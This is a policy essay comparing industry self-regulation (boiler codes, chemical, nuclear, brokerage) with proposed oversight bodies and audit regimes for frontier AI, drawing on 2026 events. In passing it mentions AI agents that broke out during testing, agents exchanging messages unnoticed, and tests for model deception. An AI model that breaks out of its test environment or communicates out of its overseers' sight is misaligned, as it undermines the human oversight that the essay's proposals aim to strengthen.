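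Other states and cities wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one place could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, set up a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code. The committee took criticism from makers and users on its drafts and published the code, dated 1914, early in 1915. It gave the maximum working pressure of a boiler shell as

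P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the joint as a share of the solid plate's, R the inside radius, and F a safety factor, set at 5 for new boilers. Take half-inch steel plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a joint 80 percent as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches. The limit is 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. An inspector could check that with a ruler, the steel maker's stamp and some arithmetic. No AI standard yet offers a comparable calculation for whether a model is safe to release.

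The code had no legal force until states wrote it into law, as nearly all eventually did. A maker may put ASME's stamp on a boiler only after an independent inspector has checked its construction. Insurers employ many of these inspectors, and states commonly accept an insurer's regular inspection of a working boiler in place of their own. An insurer that passes a bad boiler may have to pay for the damage if the boiler explodes, so it has a financial reason to be strict. In the example above, the law and the insurer together supply the missing $6 million.

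From 1992 to 2001, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels, or about 13 a year, although the country's population was more than three times what it had been in 1905. The fall wasn't all due to the code, because factories also replaced their own steam engines with electric motors, steel improved, and welded joints replaced riveted ones. But explosions had remained common for decades while boiler makers followed their own judgement.

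Boiler makers also benefited directly from the code, because they could sell one design in every state that adopted it. The code was partly a compatibility standard, which helps explain why much of the industry supported it. AI developers have a similar reason to prefer one federal rule to several state laws, although a uniform rule improves safety only if it is strict enough.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

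The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984. In 1988, its main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that followed a Canadian example. Every member had to accept a set of principles and follow six codes on areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and transport. Members assessed their own progress, and the association neither required outside inspections nor expelled members that fell short.

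King and Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the federal toxic-release inventory for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared it with plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier to begin with, which suggests that some joined to improve their reputation.

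A company that already pollutes heavily may find it harder to improve, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using the behaviour of other companies in the same industry to predict whether a company would join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants they studied was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. Both studies rely on companies' own estimates of what they released.

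The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimating that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by 69 percent. The difference makes sense if companies complied out of self-interest. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. For AI, this suggests that an industry programme would do more to prevent embarrassing break-ins than slow or untraceable harm.

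Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company also hurt the share prices of others, but less so after the industry's Responsible Care programme began. Investors apparently came to see members as safer, even though members were not reducing their pollution faster. A weak programme can therefore benefit the whole industry, which reduces the pressure to strengthen the programme.

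In the mid-2000s the association began to require members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. There is less evidence on whether this reduced pollution than there is against the original programme. All members had to comply at about the same time, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of certification from other changes in those years. The certificate covers management systems, as ISO/IEC 42001 certification does, and sets no limit on emissions. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes and found a clearer difference. The one with explicit sanctions, run by the forestry and paper industry, attracted companies with better than average records.

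### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear operators feared that another accident, at any company's plant, could shut down the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US operator joined. Political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO from the inside, named his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared fear.

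About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), including staff from other operators, spends around two weeks at each nuclear plant. The team watches crews at work, interviews them and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a closed annual meeting how their plants compare. The ratings also affect what operators pay for insurance. Their main property insurer is a mutual company they own jointly, so each operator helps pay for an accident at another's plant.

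Peer pressure did not always work. INPO had criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's management was at fault, and its top two executives left soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended on the NRC, whose power to close a plant gave executives a reason to act on bad ratings from colleagues that they could otherwise ignore.

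US reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. They generated about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have generated around 90 percent since the early 2000s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so these figures measure the combined effect of INPO and the regulator.

The usual complaint about INPO is its secrecy. A public-interest group sued for the INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when their words stay private, which is plausible, since aviation's reporting system relies on a similar promise. But the public can't tell when inspectors go easy on a plant. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither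 INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in the years it took to develop.

Competition weakens the comparison with AI. Most electric utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and some safety knowledge also helps to build better models.

### FINRA, a private body with legal powers

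US stockbrokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision since the late 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took its present form in 2007, writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA.

FINRA's authority comes from statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, must approve its rules and can add to or delete them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes its other main features: members fund it, its board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

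FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, so outsiders can measure its results. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* and found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found work in the industry again within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in misconduct. FINRA therefore detects and exposes a good deal of misconduct but seldom removes the people responsible. Both FINRA and the SEC also missed Bernard Madoff's huge fraud. FINRA's examiners had visited his brokerage for years, and he had once served on the board of its predecessor.

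### The proposals for a FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, each proposed a similar body for frontier AI. The proposals differ in important ways, though news reports often treat them as one. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, describes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Under Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to a private version without the government.

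| | Google's paper, June | Hassabis's essay, July | The companies' private plan, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | A federal agency supervises and has the final veto | Federal oversight | None |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, until a test of capability replaces that line | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks | Not settled |
| Before release | The developer attests that it followed its own safety framework | The body tests the model for up to 30 days | The body sets standards for testing, and may run tests itself |
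| Other checks | Yearly audits, reported confidentially | Outside auditors help with the tests | Outside auditors, whom the body certifies |
| Penalty for failing | Not spelled out | At first none, later no release in the US | Not set out |

In Google's version, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework until the FARO has technical standards. They would work from predefined sets of documents such as model cards, and the developer could respond to their findings and plan fixes before the report was final. Google wants these limits to protect trade secrets and security details, but they would also make the audit much weaker than an INPO inspection, in which experts from rival operators spend two weeks watching a plant run. The audit would have more in common with Responsible Care, because it would measure companies against rules they wrote themselves.

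The body Hassabis proposes would test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the method had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This is stricter than the FINRA model, because FINRA approves firms and individuals but not each product they sell. It is closer to the drug-style approval that the June executive order ruled out.

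Both proposals focus on the release of models. The agent incidents of 2026 happened mostly during training or testing, and Hassabis's 30-day review would not cover a model that never goes on sale. Thomas's requirement that models pass safety evaluations before a company's own developers use them would cover more of the danger.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly praised Hassabis's plan, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. They also write that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all want outside testing and a body able to restrict access to the most dangerous systems. Hassabis told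 Axios he hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year, with independent members holding most of the board seats, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the effort then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it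 by early 2027. Besides testing, it would set standards for reporting safety incidents, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

Critics object to the idea for different reasons. In a letter posted by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define which harms count as AI problems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*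 (2026).

Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, thinks careful design can prevent industry from capturing the body. Independent governors would hold a majority by two or three seats, and industry governors would be elected instead of each company getting a seat. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. Thomas also argues that Congress has repeatedly given private bodies the freedom to pay high salaries and move fast, but has never given a public regulator both. Senior AI engineers earn about $1 million a year, far more than civil servants can.

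FINRA's size is harder to copy. It has thousands of members, so it can discipline almost any of them without disrupting the market or its own budget. An AI body would find it much harder to bar one of its largest members, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers and the government relies on some of them for defence and intelligence work. US courts may also limit its power to expel members. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with no public supervisor would have nobody to conduct such a review, and a company it expelled could still develop AI.

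### When rivals agree on safety rules

Competitors that write rules together may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as a limit on output, and a safety motive would probably not be a defense. Companies that do safety research together but set their own timetables face much less antitrust risk.

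A national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this safety defence because the Sherman Act does not allow an industry to argue that competition itself is harmful.

Companies can use a safety standard to harm a competitor, as happened at ASME. In 1971 Hydrolevel was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader, who sat on an ASME committee, helped draft a question to ASME about such devices. He also helped shape the reply, which implied that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. The market leader's sales staff showed the reply to customers, and Hydrolevel went out of business. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and ASME had gained nothing from it. An AI standards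 body whose technical committees consist of staff from three leading developers would run the same risk each time it judged a competitor's safeguards.

In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. A body that notifies the government of its work is judged under the rule of reason and faces ordinary damages instead of triple damages. The companies that take part do not get this protection. In May 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public (Felstead, 2025).

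The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. He proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and accepted that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) notes that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. That seems like weak evidence, since executives can support the same policy without agreeing on anything, and companies may lawfully join in asking a government for new rules.

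Few people in Washington support an antitrust waiver for AI companies. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worry that it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company has the most to gain from a pause that its rivals must also observe.

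In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. Shared test methods, a common format for incident reports and minimum standards for auditors probably need no antitrust waiver if outsiders can use them on fair terms and each company still decides what to release. But a joint slowdown, which Hassabis suggests his standards body could coordinate in an emergency, would need firm legal authority.

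Public supervision could provide antitrust protection. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit over share offerings because the SEC already supervised the conduct. Thomas wants Congress to write an explicit exception for safety coordination into the law that creates the body. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield companies that take part. A private authority without government oversight would have neither protection, so although the three companies could launch it most quickly, it would have the least power to agree on anything drastic.

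### What made companies comply

Four conditions recur in the industries that followed their own safety rules. Companies suffered from one another's failures, lost something valuable if they were excluded, let inspectors in, and expected the state to act if the industry did not.

| Body | Shared reputation | Cost of exclusion | Inspection | State backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASME | Moderate | A boiler without the stamp is illegal in most states | During construction and in use, often by insurers | State law |
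| Responsible Care before certification | Strong | Almost none | Self-assessment | Weak |
| INPO | Very strong | Dearer insurance and the regulator's attention | Peer teams about every two years | The NRC can close a plant |
| FINRA | Moderate | The firm can no longer deal with the public | Regular examinations | The SEC |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned | Growing | Not set out | Undecided | None |

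A shared reputation did not by itself lead companies to set demanding standards. Chemical companies shared a reputation after Bhopal, but they could protect it by joining a programme that demanded little. AI developers share one too, since the Hugging Face breach led to demands for rules on the whole industry. But a failure at one AI developer can also send its customers to another, whereas nuclear operators could not easily lose customers to each other.

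Inspection is the condition AI companies could meet soonest. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Meta signed the accord, although Zuckerberg opposes an industry body.

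How much exclusion hurts a developer depends on people outside the industry. Meta could ignore the planned authority's standards without losing a customer, unless large buyers start to ask for the authority's approval or insurers charge more without it. Thomas suggests that the federal government could make compliance with approved standards a condition of its AI purchases, which it could do before Congress passes a law. Developers that sell to the government would then risk losing those sales if they didn't comply.

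## Checking what companies report

Companies can leave things out or make honest mistakes in both voluntary and legally required reports. In early 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The nonprofit METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The staff survey behind it was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

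Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether a report is true and complete. Truth is easier to check than completeness, because the checker can compare a claim with the data behind it. To find an omission, the checker needs access to records that the company did not cite.

| Means | Who chooses and pays the checker | Access | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
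| Evaluator by agreement | The company chooses; it may pay, or offer free use of its models | Whatever the company agrees to | Findings, often with redactions | Bad press |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The company chooses and pays | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek fines |
| EU request or evaluation | The AI Office, with public money | Documents, and the model itself | Little before a decision | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines |
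| Federal Trade Commission demand | The commission, with public money | Documents and sworn testimony | Little unless the commission brings a case | A lawsuit or settlement |
| Whistleblower | Nobody; an employee comes forward | What the employee already sees | Depends on who receives the disclosure | The authority may investigate |

### Evaluators that companies let in

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing what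 they cover. Other evaluators work under stricter terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares their terms with the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these restrictions still limit what an assessor could discover.

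### What METR could see at Anthropic

In a separate project, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix dangers. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. The researchers held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, staffing and AI use, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work.

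METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration.

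METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the research speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, but that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. That is trivially different from 2, but readers of the public version did not learn that Anthropic itself thought a doubling plausible. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

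In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones, and it had already been preparing its own analysis, so it is unclear whether METR's findings hastened the announcement.

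Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the assessment discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where they rested on redacted material. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow further progress.

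Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to keep them from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government that can protect secrets.

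The project showed that a company's public account was rosier than its private one, which no outsider could have learned from published documents. However, METR may not have seen everything important. It relied on records and interviews, and did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived, so further data might have changed it again.

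### The audits Illinois will require

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors sooner, but no law sets the terms of that work. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law requires the auditor to have proven competence in frontier model safety, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and prohibits fees that depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may impose security and confidentiality rules.

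The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. It must also send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the law firm Clark Hill. An audit that finds problems could prompt the attorney general to investigate, but a heavily redacted report might not contain enough evidence to prove a violation.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini say it covers the law's requirements on safety frameworks, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says it covers compliance with the whole act. The difference could matter because developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. An auditor with the wider scope could compare those summaries with the underlying assessments,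 while one with the narrower scope might check only whether the company had followed a framework it wrote itself.

### European demands for documents and models

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can decide which documents and information to request from a provider of a general-purpose model. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

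Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

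The Commission used the first of these powers in its 2026 requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. Because the Act exempts development work, any attempt by the office to examine a research prototype would make a legal dispute likely.

### Subpoenas and insiders

The Federal Trade Commission can compel documents and sworn testimony from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted records on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding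 AI safety probe*.

A company can ask the commission to narrow such a demand, and if the company still refuses, the commission can ask a court to enforce it. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, a threat that no invited evaluator can make. Investigators can compare a public safety claim with what executives told each other at the time. But the commission looks for violations of consumer law, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having deceived a customer. The commission also keeps most of what it collects confidential, so other developers may learn nothing from an investigation that ends without a case.

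Congress also has subpoena powers and can use them without suspecting a violation. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should use them to find out what Anthropic knows about the acceleration of its research.

All of these bodies need to know what to ask for, and employees can tell them. The OpenAI team that noticed agents exchanging messages in late May 2026 knew about a problem that no regulator would have thought to request documents about. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's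 general whistleblower law protects others who report legal violations.

Illinois will impose stronger internal reporting duties from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European AI Office opened its own confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Employees may misread what they have seen, so a disclosure is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a finding.

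### The case for "trust but verify"

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, proposes that California combine these methods with company discretion. Companies know the most about their models, so the state would trust them to design their own safety practices, but public bodies would verify the companies' claims.

SB 53 so far relies much more on trust than on verification. Cal OES cannot demand the data behind a summary, and developers do not have to undergo outside audits. The Carnegie team acknowledges that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without those additions, the law will mainly show what companies choose to write down. The Illinois audits and the EU's powers are closer to the Carnegie design than California's law is.

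### Can anyone do the checking?

Few people are qualified to check what companies report. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The volume of test runs supports his objection, since an auditor who read a random 5,000 of Anthropic's 140,000 runs would have had about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the three break-ins among them.

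Evaluators therefore use AI to read the records. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one said the agents' work often missed key details. The shortage also means that governments, evaluators and AI companies draw on the same small pool of people. METR assists the European AI Office and also assesses the companies that office regulates. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third Cal OES. More money should help, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but training people takes longer.

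Auditors may also be lenient with whoever pays them. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's auditor can hire another the next. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A state could copy all three changes for AI audits, although random assignment works poorly when only a few firms can do the audits.

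Refusing cash does not remove all of METR's ties to AI companies. Gyges points out that METR accepts free use of models, which is valuable, that METR itself discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and the companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. He is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but his claim that it cannot be a meaningful check goes too far, since METR published an unwelcome finding two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut. A less friendly company or a more damaging finding would be a harder test of whether METR can act as a check.

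Secrecy makes it difficult to tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly, so outside investigators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy what works, and independent scientists could judge the evaluators. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Six weeks later, Anthropic's redactions showed how far a company can limit this approach. Some material has to stay secret, including test questions that developers could train their models to answer. The public could get a redacted report and a regulator the full one, but the regulator would need staff able to understand it.

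Many governments do not have enough experts to check what companies report. The European AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on the most powerful models. Illinois will send its audits to an agency whose main experience is with floods and other emergencies. Such governments may be tempted to let the companies' own experts do the checking.

### What happened when Boeing checked itself

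For decades, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, authorised aircraft makers' employees to do much of the work of certifying new planes, because it could never employ enough engineers to do it all itself. Boeing selected and paid its employees who did this work. By the time it developed the 737 MAX, there were about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

The new plane had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which led the agency to leave the software out of its report on pilot training.

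A 2020 congressional investigation found that 39 percent of the authorised employees who answered a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. Many had engineering competence and excellent access, both of which outside AI evaluators often lack. But their careers depended on the company they were checking, and the FAA knew too little about the plane to notice when information was missing.

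Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do this work and assign its own safety advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The agency must also examine a new critical feature itself before delegating decisions about it. In 2019, the FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each 737 MAX.

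Problems remained after the reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and a month later an expert review found that Boeing's system still left room for retaliation against the employees doing the checks. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some final certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare Boeing's work with its own, but only because it kept inspectors who can do the job. A government that left AI evaluation entirely to developers' auditors could not make this comparison. Applied to AI, the rule on new features would also leave little to delegate, because the abilities that most need checking in a frontier model are usually the new ones.
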